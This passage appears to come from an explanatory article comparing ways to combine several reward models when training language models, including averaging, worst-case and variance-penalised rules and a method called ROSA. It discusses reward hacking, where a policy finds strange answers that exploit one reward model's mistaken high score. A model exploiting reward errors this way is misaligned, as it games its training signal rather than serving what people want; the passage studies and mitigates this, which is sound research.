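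Averaging can cancel out opposing rewards. In one experiment, a small network produced strings of whole numbers. One reward function gave 1 point if every number had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if every number had the opposite parity. The other function was its negative. The average was therefore 0 for every string, and ordinary training learned nothing, while ROSA learned to produce each kind of string about half the time. Ordinary training still maximized the average reward, since every policy has the same average. The variety ROSA learned is useful only if someone later chooses among the answers.

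In a larger test, they trained a language model with 2 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using eight judges per problem. A judge gave 1 if the answer matched its target and 0 otherwise, but only six, three or one of the eight had the right target. ROSA held up better than ordinary training on the mean, the worst case, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Working out what the right answer scores under each rule shows what went wrong with caution:

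| Judges with the right target | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.21 |

An answer that matches no judge scores 0 under all three rules. The worst-case rule therefore gives the model nothing to learn from once a single judge is wrong, and with three correct judges the third rule scores the right answer below one that no judge accepts. The cautious rules do unusually badly with all-or-nothing judges, since real reward models mostly differ by degrees. The ROSA models also did better on a set of new competition problems when they had several attempts at each, a measure that favours variety.

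### When caution is justified

Optimising the mean of several reward models can exploit an error in just one of them. Suppose an ordinary answer gets 3 from all five models, while a strange answer gets 2 from four of them and a mistaken 10 from the fifth. The strange answer has the higher mean, 3.6 to 3. A language model that searches widely enough will find many such answers. Using the minimum instead rules this one out, because its lowest score is 2 and the ordinary answer's is 3. Coste and colleagues defend the minimum because it protects against overoptimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. They admit that it can also hurt performance, since a single model that underrates a good answer gives it a low score.

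This is a strong argument against weighting five reward models equally, but a weaker one against averaging in general. If each model had a 20% chance of being right about the strange answer, choosing it would be a good bet. It is a bad bet because five random seeds are not five equally likely accounts of what people want. If developers knew that a lone high score is right only 5% of the time, they could use that figure as its weight. The average would then be 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4, and the ordinary answer would win without a special rule.

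Developers seldom have such a figure, especially for answers unlike anything in their data, so a cautious rule may be their best protection. But that protection depends on details the data don't determine, such as which models are in the ensemble and the zero point of each model's scale. Hahami and colleagues accept part of this, saying that the exponential rule is only as good as the distribution it starts from and that the spread of the scores has to track how wrong the scores are likely to be. They support the rule with a derivation and one small illustration, and have not trained a language model with it.

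Their derivation also gives a rule with the signs reversed, β × log(average of e^(r/β)), which raises the score of an uncertain answer. It comes from treating the reward as evidence about which answers are optimal. With the even split and β = 1, option D gets 5.64 from the cautious rule, 6.5 from the mean and 7.36 from the optimistic rule. All three use the same two scores and probabilities, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution. There must also be a reason to expect that errors will be exploited.

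That reason applies to faulty models, but not to people who want different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward both where an ensemble disagrees and where human raters vary. In the earlier example with raters split 70 to 30, Y has a higher average reward than X, 1.5 against 0.7, but its variance is 5.25 against 0.21. Any variance penalty with λ above about 0.16 therefore makes X win. Nobody has made or exploited an error here, and Y loses because the minority's strong preference for it raises its variance.
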